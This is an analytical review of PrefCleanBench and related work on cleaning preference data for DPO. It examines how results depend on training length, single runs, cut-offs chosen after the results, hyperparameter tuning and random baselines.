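Two methods use prompt tags to select about 6,000 prompts for complexity or diversity. The last three use instruction-following difficulty (IFD). One removes pairs based on the chosen response's score, and the other two remove or flip the pairs with the smallest difference between the two responses' scores.

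The main experiment used Llama3-8B as the base model. Each model went through one epoch of SFT on the chosen responses, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 96, then one epoch of DPO, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 64 and β = 0.1. The DPO stage used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Both stages truncated examples to 512 tokens.

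Yeh and Li then had each model answer test prompts. They used a gold reward model to compute the average reward of the answers, and GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of the model trained on uncleaned data, which gave the win-tie rate.

### The main results

These are the average rewards, with the best in each column in bold:

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
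|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward margin, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward margin, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, remove | **7.29** | **4.25** | **8.48** | **6.83** |
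| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Prompt complexity | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Prompt diversity | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| IFD, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| IFD difference, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| IFD difference, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Majority voting with removal has the highest average reward on all four datasets. It beats no cleaning by 2.16 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, 1.29 on Anthropic-HH, 0.33 on HelpSteer2 and 0.14 on UltraFeedback. By win-tie rate, which counts ties as successes, it comes first only on HelpSteer2.

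Cleaning the data lowered the average reward more often than it raised it. Only 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset gave a higher average reward than the uncleaned data, and on UltraFeedback only three of the 13 methods did. One of these, flipping by reward margin, was ahead by just 0.005.

Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other gold reward models. Under OffsetBias, majority voting with removal again led on all four datasets. Under QRM, it led on two, and on UltraFeedback the model trained on uncleaned data scored higher than all 13 others. The gain on UltraFeedback therefore depends on the gold reward model used. On the other three datasets, majority voting with removal beats no cleaning under all three reward models.

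### Removing flagged pairs or flipping them

Five ways of flagging pairs have both a removal and a flipping version, which gives 20 direct comparisons across the four datasets. Removal has the higher average reward in 16.

Yeh and Li's explanation is that a pair can be flawed in various ways, and flipping corrects only a wrong label. Where annotators agreed that both responses were bad, Yeh and colleagues traced 39% of the unreliability to harmful suggestions and 36% to misinformation.

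Yeh and Li also read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The responses to these tended to be generic or made up, so neither ranking of the two responses was worth learning. Some flagged pairs had correct labels, and flipping them made them wrong.

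This is plausible, but removal and flipping differ in more than how they treat the labels. Removal also shortens training, and flipping also changes the SFT data. If a flipped label was originally correct, the model first learns to copy the worse response in SFT, and DPO then pushes it further in that direction. Starting every DPO run from the same SFT model would have shown how much of the damage happens during SFT.

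The comparison between flipping and no cleaning is better controlled, because both use the same number of pairs and updates. Flipping does worse than no cleaning in 17 of 20 cases. The advice not to flip every pair a method flags is among the benchmark's best-supported findings, though it applies to a pipeline where flipping also changes the SFT data.

Yeh and Li's explanation for why a committee does better than a single judge is less convincing. They found that when GPT-4o and the committee disagreed on a pair, the two responses were usually similar in quality. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge has to pick one and keeps the pair about half the time, while a committee gives mixed votes and is more likely to remove it. But the majority rule removes a pair only if at least four of the six models vote against the label. If each vote is effectively a coin toss,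 the probability of that is 22/64, or 34%, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than a single judge. The committee may just be better at judging, since its six reward models were chosen for their high scores on a public benchmark.

### How much to remove

Two of the removal methods need a cut-off, so Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs. The average rewards were:

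| Dataset (no cleaning) | Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH (6.00) | Reward margin | 6.14 | 5.93 | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| | IFD difference | 6.06 | 5.78 | 5.82 | 5.80 |
| UltraFeedback (4.11) | Reward margin | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.73 |
| | IFD difference | 4.17 | 3.72 | 3.71 | 3.99 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (6.32) | Reward margin | 6.00 | 6.48 | 5.88 | 5.87 |
| | IFD difference | 7.11 | 6.32 | 6.93 | 6.72 |
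| HelpSteer2 (6.51) | Reward margin | 5.66 | 6.53 | 6.40 | 6.54 |
| | IFD difference | 5.81 | 6.56 | 6.75 | 6.71 |

They conclude that the best share lies between 20% and 30%, which would match the amount of noise known to exist in Anthropic-HH. The win-tie rates partly support this, since five of the eight rows peak in that range. The average rewards don't support it, since four rows peak at 10%, three at 20% or 30%, and one at 40%. On UltraFeedback, removing more pairs by reward margin lowers the reward at every step. The best share seems to depend on the dataset, and probably on the method as well.

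### Other alignment algorithms and base models

Yeh and Li ran wider tests on the two methods they call the best: majority voting with removal, and selection by prompt complexity. Choosing prompt complexity is debatable, because prompt diversity has a higher average reward on three of the four datasets.

The benchmark includes Llama3-8B trained with eight alignment algorithms: DPO, CPO, SLiC, KTO, AOT, IPO, rDPO and ORPO. All eight train the model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The benchmark does not include PPO, so it provides no evidence about pipelines that first train a reward model on preference data. It also includes DPO runs on five base models: Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, phi-2 and Llama3.2-1B.

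The table counts the runs in which each method has a higher average reward than no cleaning:

| | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, eight algorithms | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 30 of 32 |
| Prompt complexity, eight algorithms | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 25 of 32 |
| Majority vote, five base models | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 15 of 20 |
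| Prompt complexity, five base models | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 10 of 20 |

Both methods carry over better to new algorithms than to new base models. Prompt complexity wins half of its 20 comparisons across base models, the rate expected of a method with no effect. Majority voting never loses on Anthropic-HH or PKU-SafeRLHF when the base model changes, but it wins only half the time on the other two datasets.

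These totals slightly overstate how well both methods perform. Both sets of comparisons include the runs with Llama3-8B and DPO, and Yeh and Li chose the two methods because of their results in those runs. Without those runs, majority voting wins 26 of 28 comparisons across algorithms and 11 of 16 across base models, and prompt complexity wins 22 of 28 and 7 of 16. Yeh and Li didn't test the other 11 methods across algorithms and base models, so one of them might have done better than either of these two.

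### Fewer pairs also mean fewer updates

When datasets differ in size, "the same recipe" can mean either that the model sees the same number of examples or that it makes the same number of passes over the data. Gadre and colleagues fix the number of examples seen, so at their largest scale a model makes two passes over a dataset of 6.4 billion examples and four over one of 3.2 billion. Yeh and Li fix the number of passes at one, so a smaller dataset means a shorter training run.

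For most of the cleaning methods the difference is moderate. For the two tag-based methods it is enormous, as the number of DPO updates at a batch size of 64 shows:

| Dataset | Updates, all pairs | Updates, 6,000 pairs | Change in reward, complexity | Change in reward, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 2,512 | 94 | +0.72 | +0.77 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1,141 | 94 | +0.72 | +0.86 |
| UltraFeedback | 857 | 94 | −0.11 | −0.20 |
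| HelpSteer2 | 136 | 94 | +0.01 | +0.17 |

SFT shrinks as well. On Anthropic-HH it falls from 1,675 updates to about 63.

A shorter run can produce a better model even if the data is no better. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related algorithms, and measured their quality during the epoch. When β, which sets the pull towards the starting model, was small, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the epoch and then got worse. A run on all of Anthropic-HH passes that quarter mark after 628 updates, while a run on 6,000 pairs ends after 94. It is unclear whether PrefCleanBench's β of 0.1 is small enough to cause the same decline. If it is, a random 6,000 pairs might also beat the full dataset.

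The table gives slight evidence of this. One method selects prompts for complexity and the other for diversity, yet they have similar effects on every dataset. Both gain the most on the two largest datasets, where they also cut the number of updates the most. UltraFeedback fits this pattern less well, because its updates fall by almost 90% and both methods lose. Dataset size can't explain all the results, but it could explain much of the gain on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF.

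The missing control is a model trained on 6,000 random pairs. It would receive the same number of pairs and updates as the tag-based methods, so any remaining difference would come from the choice of pairs. If it scored about 6.7 on Anthropic-HH, selecting pairs by prompt complexity would be no better than random selection there. The main table has no such model for any method, so the gains from the tag-based methods are not evidence that tags are useful.

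Another control is to train on the small dataset for longer. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) did this with an encoder model trained on labelled examples. With four epochs for every dataset, 5% of the data gave 12 updates and the full pool gave 160. Training on the 5% for 54 epochs brought the number of updates level with the full pool, but most of the gap in accuracy remained. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that the shortage of examples caused the gap, because the extra epochs repeat the same 143 rows. In PrefCleanBench, 6,000 pairs would need about 27 epochs to match a single pass over Anthropic-HH, and that much repetition would cause problems of its own.

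This objection is weaker against majority voting than against the tag-based methods. The sweep of cut-offs is a rough substitute for random removal, because it shortened training by 10% to 40% using two other rules. None of its eight runs on Anthropic-HH had an average reward above 6.33, while majority voting reached 7.29. On PKU-SafeRLHF, none exceeded 7.11, while majority voting reached 8.48. Shorter training is unlikely to explain gains this large unless the committee removed far more than 40% of the pairs.

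A removal rate that high seems improbable. Djuhera and colleagues found that a single reward model contradicted only 20% to 30% of the labels in four preference datasets, including UltraFeedback. They also report that pairs with contradicted labels degrade performance, which independently supports removing them. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, majority voting is less than 0.1 points ahead of the best run in the sweep, so this argument doesn't strengthen the case for majority voting there.

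### One run for each result

The main results come from single training runs. In the required NeurIPS checklist, Yeh and Li answer "yes" to the question about error bars and point to their results with other gold reward models. Those results show how much the score depends on the choice of gold reward model, but not how much it would change if the same training were repeated with another seed.

The sweep suggests how large that variation might be. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing 10%, 20% and 30% of the pairs by IFD difference gave rewards of 7.11, 6.32 and 6.93. Each of these datasets contains the next one and is only slightly larger, so their quality is unlikely to fall and rise so sharply. Chance differences between runs are a more likely explanation. If those differences can reach about half a point, the leads of less than 0.1 points over the second-best method on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2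 mean very little. The gains of 1.29 and 2.16 over no cleaning on the other two datasets are more likely to be real.

Some results are odd enough to need repeating. Any pair that all six committee models vote against also has a majority against it, so the unanimous rule removes only a subset of the pairs that the majority rule removes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing this subset lowered the average reward from 6.3 to 3.3, while removing the larger set raised it to 8.5. Wrong labels can't easily explain this, and neither can an unlucky seed, since both flipping versions of the vote also ended near 3.2.

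The tests of other algorithms contain two more outliers. On UltraFeedback, majority voting raised the average reward by 2.5 points under ORPO, but by 0.03 to 0.34 points under the other seven algorithms. On HelpSteer2 under CPO, majority voting lowered the reward by 2.6 points, even though GPT-4o judged the same model's answers to be as good or better 70.5% of the time.

Repeating the most important runs would have taken relatively little compute. Yeh and Li report that SFT takes less than two hours on four H200 GPUs and preference training less than an hour and a half. Training with two extra seeds for majority voting and for no cleaning, on all four datasets, would produce 16 more models and take at most 56 hours.

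### Cut-offs chosen after the results

For the reward-margin and IFD methods, the main table reports the best of the four cut-offs. Yeh and Li chose it using the same results they report, so each method had four chances to get a high score by luck. If the cut-offs made no real difference and the runs were independent, the best of the four would still score about one standard deviation above the average.

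"Best" also seems to mean the best win-tie rate. The main table uses the cut-off with the highest win-tie rate in seven of the sweep's eight rows, but the cut-off with the highest average reward in only four. The choice of metric can change a conclusion. On UltraFeedback, removal by IFD difference has an average reward of 3.99 in the main table, below the 4.11 for no cleaning. With the 10% cut-off, its average reward would have been 4.17.

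Majority voting's first place still holds. The committee's rule has no cut-off to adjust, so only rival methods got extra chances, and none of the 32 rewards in the sweep is higher than majority voting's on the same dataset. The extra chances do weaken comparisons between the adjustable methods and the rest, such as removal by reward margin against GPT-4o's judgements.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that their evaluation is limited because nobody knows which pairs in these datasets are really mislabeled. They judge a cleaning method only by the final model, so they can't say what share of the bad pairs it finds or how many good pairs it removes. They suggest building a benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels. They also warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, and a higher average reward would not reveal this loss.

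### Fixed recipes with more controls

Later work shows that most of the missing controls are compatible with a fixed recipe. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) compares ways of filtering UltraFeedback during DPO, including random removal. Its random and reward-based filters discard 5% or 10% of the pairs in each batch, so the number of updates stays the same. All runs start from the same SFT model, and each method uses the same five seeds. The main weakness is that the paper evaluates methods by how often the trained model ranks held-out pairs correctly. The 2024 study of overoptimisation found that, for DPO, this kind of accuracy has little or no relation to the quality of the model's answers.

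Researchers also use the fixed recipe to test AI agents as data curators. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) introduced Curation-Bench, in which an agent writes a script that selects training data, receives the test scores of a model trained on the selection, and revises the script. The agent can't change the model, the recipe or the tests. In the main task, which uses instructions about images rather than preference pairs, every method selects up to 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000.

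Kang and colleagues ran random selection ten times, with an average score of 31.9 and a best of 32.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made ten attempts in each of three sessions, and its best score per session averaged 33.7. Two published selection methods scored 33.3 and 33.2. Because the agent's score is a best of ten, the fair comparison is with the best random run, which gives a gain of 1.2 points instead of the 1.8 measured from the random average. The agent also saw its results on the final tests after every attempt, feedback that random selection cannot use.

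## The case for tuning the training to each dataset

Once developers have settled on a dataset, they tune the learning rate, batch size and other training settings to suit it. A comparison that uses one fixed recipe for every dataset doesn't match this practice. It can favour whichever dataset happens to suit the recipe, and the ranking of the datasets may change after tuning. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* and propose judging each dataset by the best model that developers can train on it.

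The two views lead to different objectives. Let L(D, λ) be the validation loss, meaning the loss on held-out text, of a model trained on dataset D with settings λ:

Fixed recipe: choose the D with the lowest L(D, λ₀)

Tuned recipe: choose the D with the lowest min over λ in Λ of L(D, λ)

Here λ₀ is the shared recipe and Λ is the range of settings that developers can feasibly search. The tuned objective still requires someone to choose what Λ contains. If Λ contains only λ₀, the two objectives are the same.

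### A reversal from a small change in learning rate

Wang and colleagues studied the text that models learn from before alignment. They built 23 datasets: ten mixtures of sources from the Pile (a large public text collection), three widely used web datasets, six blends of higher- and lower-quality web text, and four variants of DCLM, the dataset from DataComp-LM, with stricter rules against repetition. For example, DCLM's normal filter discards a document if repeated five-word sequences make up more than 15% of its characters. One variant lowers that limit to 8% and also tightens the limits for longer sequences.

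They trained GPT-2 Small (125 million parameters) on DCLM and on this variant, using two similar learning rates and three seeds. DCLM had the better validation loss and average score on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the variant did better on both measures at the higher rate.

DataComp-LM found no such reversal, possibly because its three datasets were less alike than these two, which differ only in how strict one filter is. Two curation methods applied to the same preference pool can also produce similar datasets.

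Of the six blends of web text, the one with 70% higher-quality text worked best for a Pythia model with a billion parameters at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻³. When each blend had its own best learning rate, validation loss was more than 0.05 lower on the 50% blend than on the 70% blend. Blends with more of the higher-quality text needed higher learning rates, so the choice of rate affected how useful the quality filter seemed.

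### Why the learning rate can change the order

Wang and colleagues explain the reversals by looking at a single training step. If a model takes one step of size η along the training gradient, a Taylor expansion gives the approximate change in validation loss:

change ≈ −ηa + (η²/2)b

The first term contains a = ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ_train, which measures how well the training gradient lines up with the validation gradient. The second contains b = ∇ℓ_trainᵀ H ∇ℓ_train, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. The quantity b measures how sharply the validation loss curves along the direction of the step, so a long step overshoots when b is large.

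Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and b = 20, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and b = 8. These invented values give the following changes in loss, where lower is better:

| | η = 0.01 | η = 0.05 | η = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | −0.0090 | −0.025 | 0 |
| Dataset B | −0.0076 | −0.030 | −0.040 |

Dataset A does better than dataset B at the smallest step size because its gradient is better aligned. The curvature term grows with the square of the step size η, so B does better once η exceeds 0.033. The best step size, a/b, is 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B.

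### Ranking datasets with very small learning rates

Tuning the training to every dataset takes a lot of compute. For their larger models, Wang and colleagues searched six learning rates, four batch sizes and three values of weight decay, or 72 settings per dataset. To use less compute, they propose training a small proxy model with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, and ranking the datasets by its validation loss.

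They tested this with three proxies of 70 to 125 million parameters, comparing each proxy's ranking of the 23 datasets with the ranking from a tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.75 when the proxies used ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 when they used small ones. Choosing from the top few datasets of a proxy trained at an ordinary learning rate could raise the larger model's validation loss by more than 0.25, while small learning rates kept the increase close to zero.

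The one-step expansion doesn't explain this success. In the table above, A is better at the smallest step, but B is better when each dataset has its best step. The largest possible improvement is a²/(2b), which depends on the curvature as well as the alignment. The support for small learning rates therefore comes from the experiments and from a theorem about a simpler kind of model.

The theorem concerns random-feature models, which are two-layer networks with a random, frozen first layer and a trainable second layer. Suppose two datasets differ in the lowest validation loss that an infinitely wide network could reach when trained on each. Wang and colleagues prove that the datasets will on average rank in the same order when a wide enough network is trained on each for long enough with a small enough learning rate. The learning rate also has a lower limit, because the steps must add up to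 enough training, and this limit falls as the number of steps rises.

The proof assumes squared loss, a target that the infinitely wide network can learn exactly, and noise-free training labels. The last assumption seriously limits how well the proof applies to preference data, where wrong labels are one of the main reasons for curation.

### Does this apply to preference data?

The proxy method would be hard to apply directly to DPO. A model trained with a tiny learning rate would give nearly the same answers as the SFT model, so a judge would have little to compare. Researchers could use the loss on held-out pairs instead, but this loss is a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) found that the settings with the lowest validation loss scored, on average, at least halfway down from the best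 settings to the worst on benchmarks.

The broader argument that each dataset needs its own settings could still hold. In DPO, the learning rate and β both affect how far the model moves from its starting point. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) shows both effects in a model that edits molecules. Higher learning rates improved the desired properties but left the molecules less similar to the originals, while higher values of β had the opposite effect.

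Developers do tune these settings. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, they searched over the learning rate and the number of preference pairs together, because performance peaked at a point that depended on the task. They chose 150,000 pairs and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ for the 7B reasoning model, and 260,000 pairs and 10⁻⁶ for the 7B instruction model. The two models differ in more than their preference data, so the data may not explain the twelvefold difference in learning rate.

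The most direct evidence comes from Mahadik and colleagues, who trained five sizes of Qwen3 with DPO on two datasets, Dolci-Instruct-DPO and UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT model at each size. They tried the same nine settings on each dataset, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The table shows the best settings by average performance on eleven benchmarks. The regret from using one dataset's best setting on the other is 0 if that setting is also the best of the nine there and 1 if it is the worst.

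| Model size | Best for Dolci (learning rate, β) | Best for UltraFeedback (learning rate, β) | Regret, Dolci's best on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback's best on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
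| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting for each dataset was the worst for the other. Each setting had only one training run, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If the rankings of settings on the two datasets were unrelated, the best setting for one would come last on the other only one time in nine, but it did so in all four cases.

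Poor settings can also lower performance by more than DPO raises it. In a wider search on the 4B model with Dolci, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would beat the worst in about 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's total improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than the SFT model it started from.

The best settings may differ between the datasets more because of their size than their content. One epoch takes 2,031 updates on Dolci but only 469 on UltraFeedback. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so the learning rate times the number of updates gives a rough limit on how far the weights can move. For the 8B and 14B models, this product is 0.0020 with Dolci's best settings and 0.0019 with UltraFeedback's, so UltraFeedback's higher learning rate almost exactly makes up for its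 shorter run. Size may not explain everything, because the best β also differed and UltraFeedback's best learning rate was always the highest one tested.

A curation method that shrinks the dataset may also raise the best learning rate. PrefCleanBench's shared training settings could therefore have helped or hurt the results for its 6,000-pair subsets.

### Noisy pairs, large margins and the best β

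Other experiments changed the content of the pairs. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) trained Pythia models on Anthropic-HH and on a version with larger differences between the two responses, made by replacing each rejected response with a weaker model's answer. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4B model's win rate from 42% to 33%, but on the modified pairs, raising β tended to improve win rates. A comparison at β = 0.1 therefore favours the original pairs more than one at β = 0.5 does. The dispute over large and small reward margins may depend partly on the choice of β, although Wu and colleagues created their large differences by replacing responses, not by selecting pairs from a pool.

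Studies of noisy data disagree about whether to raise or lower β. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) mixed in pairs of poor responses written by an unrefined GPT-2 model and found that the best β fell as the share of these pairs rose. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model judged its own answers, which produced unreliable labels. The trained model solved 5.06% of problems at the first attempt with β = 0.1, compared with 13.56% in the best configuration, which used β = 5.

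These results may reflect different kinds of noise. If the labels are close to arbitrary, each update pushes the model in an arbitrary direction, so a strong pull towards the starting model limits the harm. If the starting model is poor, a weak pull lets training move further away from it. Noisy data therefore doesn't always need a higher β, and researchers can't choose a fair β just from an estimate of how noisy a dataset is.

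The number of epochs can matter too. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of generating preference pairs for mathematics, training for five epochs on each. With the alignment algorithm ORPO, pairs from ordinary sampling scored 51.8% on a set of 500 problems at their best epoch, compared with 50.6% for pairs built from deliberately varied solution methods. Averaged over the five epochs, the varied pairs led by 49.7% to 49.1%. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so these results illustrate how the order can change but are not good evidence about which data is better.

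Some experiments found little sensitivity to hyperparameters. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selected prompts by how much preferences varied among their possible responses. It repeated the experiment with β = 0.01, and training on the highest-variance prompts still beat training on random or low-variance prompts for every combination of model and dataset. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest differences between learning rates and between values of β. Its task was paraphrase detection, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one, so it had little of the ambiguity found in chat data.

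Together, these studies are good evidence that the best DPO settings depend on the data. They are much weaker evidence that changing the settings changes how datasets rank, because one dataset can outperform another at every learning rate tested even if their best learning rates differ.

### Objections to tuning

Supporters of a fixed recipe can answer that tuning takes too much compute. PrefCleanBench's main experiment needs 56 DPO runs, one for each cleaned or uncleaned dataset. Trying nine settings per dataset would raise that to 504.

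Shorter trial runs can reduce the compute needed for tuning. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of settings after about 30% of training with the final ranking, and found correlations from 0.63 for the 14B model to 0.90 for the 1.7B model. Training all nine settings for 30% of an epoch and then finishing only the best two takes the equivalent of 4.1 full runs instead of 9. This approach may miss the best setting, particularly for larger models, but the same risk would apply to every dataset.

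Tuning also creates more chances to benefit from luck, even if every dataset gets the same number of attempts. The best of nine equally good settings will score about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points on one dataset and 1.5 on another, picking the best setting adds about 0.7 points to the first dataset's score and 2.2 to the second's. The second dataset gains a 1.5-point advantage from luck because its training is less stable. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the settings on one set of prompts, retraining with new seeds and reporting the scores on other prompts.

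Uneven tuning is another problem. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a search for DPO settings on an initial set of legal preference data. Accuracy ranged from 70.1% with β = 0.01 to 73.7% with β = 0.1. The chosen settings were then reused on an enlarged dataset without a new search, and accuracy with the same seed was 72.7%. The extra data may have been slightly harmful, or the settings may have suited the original data better. The original score also had an advantage because the settings were chosen using the same test set on which accuracy was reported.

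Even a search designed for fairness can give one algorithm more attempts than another. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which compares alignment algorithms, uses a two-stage search for "fairness and efficiency". The first stage tries seven values of β for DPO. For SimPO, a related algorithm, it tries two values of β and six of another setting, which makes 12 attempts if the search covers every combination. SimPO has more settings to tune, so it isn't obvious whether it is fairer to give both algorithms the same number of attempts or to search their settings equally thoroughly. Comparisons of datasets avoid this problem because they can use the same algorithm and list of settings for every dataset.

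### Equal tuning budgets

A reasonable compromise is to give every dataset the same hyperparameter search and publish all the results. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) comes close to giving every dataset the same search. It compares 21 preference datasets, using three learning rates and two values of β for DPO. Trying every combination takes six runs per dataset, or 126 in all. Wang and colleagues also kept the tuning budget constant across their datasets.

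Each dataset needs the same range of settings as well as the same number of runs. A range centred on the best settings for the full pool may not include the best learning rate for a small subset. If a dataset's best result is at the edge of the range, researchers should extend the range for every dataset. They also need to use the same rule to choose each dataset's best run, and to decide beforehand whether to measure the budget in runs or in computing time. A run on 6,000 pairs takes about a tenth of the computing time of a run on 60,000, so equal computing time would allow about ten times as many runs.

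Publishing the full sweep lets readers apply either view of fairness. In a table with datasets as rows and settings as columns, each column is a fixed-recipe comparison, and the best score in each row gives the tuned comparison. Readers can also estimate each dataset's result under a smaller tuning budget by averaging the best score over all subsets of, say, three settings.

It also helps to report how far training moved each model. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) tested four learning rates for each β on UltraFeedback and plotted win rates against KL divergence from the starting model. The same plot for different datasets would show whether one dataset produces better answers at the same KL divergence or only moves the model further under the shared recipe.

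### How often do rankings reverse?

Mahadik and colleagues have released the benchmark scores from all their runs, so researchers could do a first check without any new training. For each of the 45 combinations of nine shared settings and five model sizes, they could see whether Dolci or UltraFeedback gives the better model, and whether the same dataset is better when the training is tuned to each one. But the two datasets have different sources and sizes, so the check would provide little evidence about curation methods applied to the same pool of data.

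A better test would use five subsets of UltraFeedback, each with 30,000 pairs: a random half, the halves with the largest and smallest reward margins, the half with the best chosen responses and a half selected for diverse prompts. Equal sizes would keep the number of updates the same. Training on each subset with four learning rates, three values of β and three seeds would require 180 DPO runs. Mahadik and colleagues' runs on all of UltraFeedback took about 8 GPU-hours each for the 4B model, so 180 runs on half the data would take roughly 720 GPU-hours.

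The five subsets form ten pairs, which gives 120 comparisons across the 12 settings. Researchers would count how often a pair's order at a given setting differs from its order after tuning, and how often two seeds at the same setting disagree. If the two rates are similar, a fixed recipe is good enough for these methods, and tuning adds little except extra compute. If settings change the order much more often than seeds do, results from a single recipe should apply only to that recipe. If the order reverses only at the highest and lowest learning rates, that would support using one recipe with a learning rate from the middle of the range, which takes less compute than tuning.

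## The case for random baselines and counting the cost of selection

Comparisons under a fixed recipe and under tuned recipes both rank curated datasets against one another. Even a correct ranking can be of little use, because every method in it might do worse than picking examples at random. Supporters of a third view therefore require a curation method to beat a random subset of equal size, and also to beat random sampling when both have the same total computation for selection and training. Scoring a large pool can take more computation than the training that follows, whereas a random draw takes almost none.

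PrefCleanBench has no random baseline. Most of the studies that include one are about instruction data for SFT, though a few are about preference pairs.

### What each comparison can show

| Selected data compared with | What a win shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No training | The data improves the model | Almost any data might do so |
| The full pool | The model doesn't need the whole pool | A random subset might win too |
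| A random subset of equal size | The choice of examples matters | Scoring may cost more than it is worth |
| Random sampling at equal cost | The choice is worth its computation | The result may not hold for other pools, models or recipes |

Comparing a selection method with the untrained model and comparing it with random selection can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 examples that IFD had picked from a pool of a million. (Tingyu Xia, the first author, is not the Xia behind LESS.) The model averaged 48.7 on their benchmarks, up from 43.2 before training, so the selected data helped. But models trained on five random sets of 10,000 averaged 53.0, and one trained on the full pool averaged 57.2. Reporting only the first two numbers would have made IFD look like a success.

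### Random subsets of very large pools

IFD was one of six methods in that study, none of which needs a stronger outside model to score the data. The others were LESS; SelectIT, which has the model rate each example and corrects for its uncertainty; cross-entropy, which keeps the examples with the highest loss; DiverseEvol, which keeps adding examples unlike those already chosen; and ZIP, which prefers text that compresses poorly and so has little repetition. Each method picked 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and another 10,000 from about 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. Xia and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B on each selection for three epochs.

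Across the 24 combinations of method, pool and model, the selected data scored above the average of the five random draws in 9, above the best draw in 5 and below the worst in 10. If each method were equivalent to a sixth random draw, it would come first in about 4 combinations and last in about 4. The methods therefore beat the best random draw about as often as chance would predict, but fell below the worst much more often than chance would predict.

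The best and worst random draws differed by 1.0 to 2.4 points, depending on the pool and model. A paper with a single random draw could easily report a one-point gain by luck.

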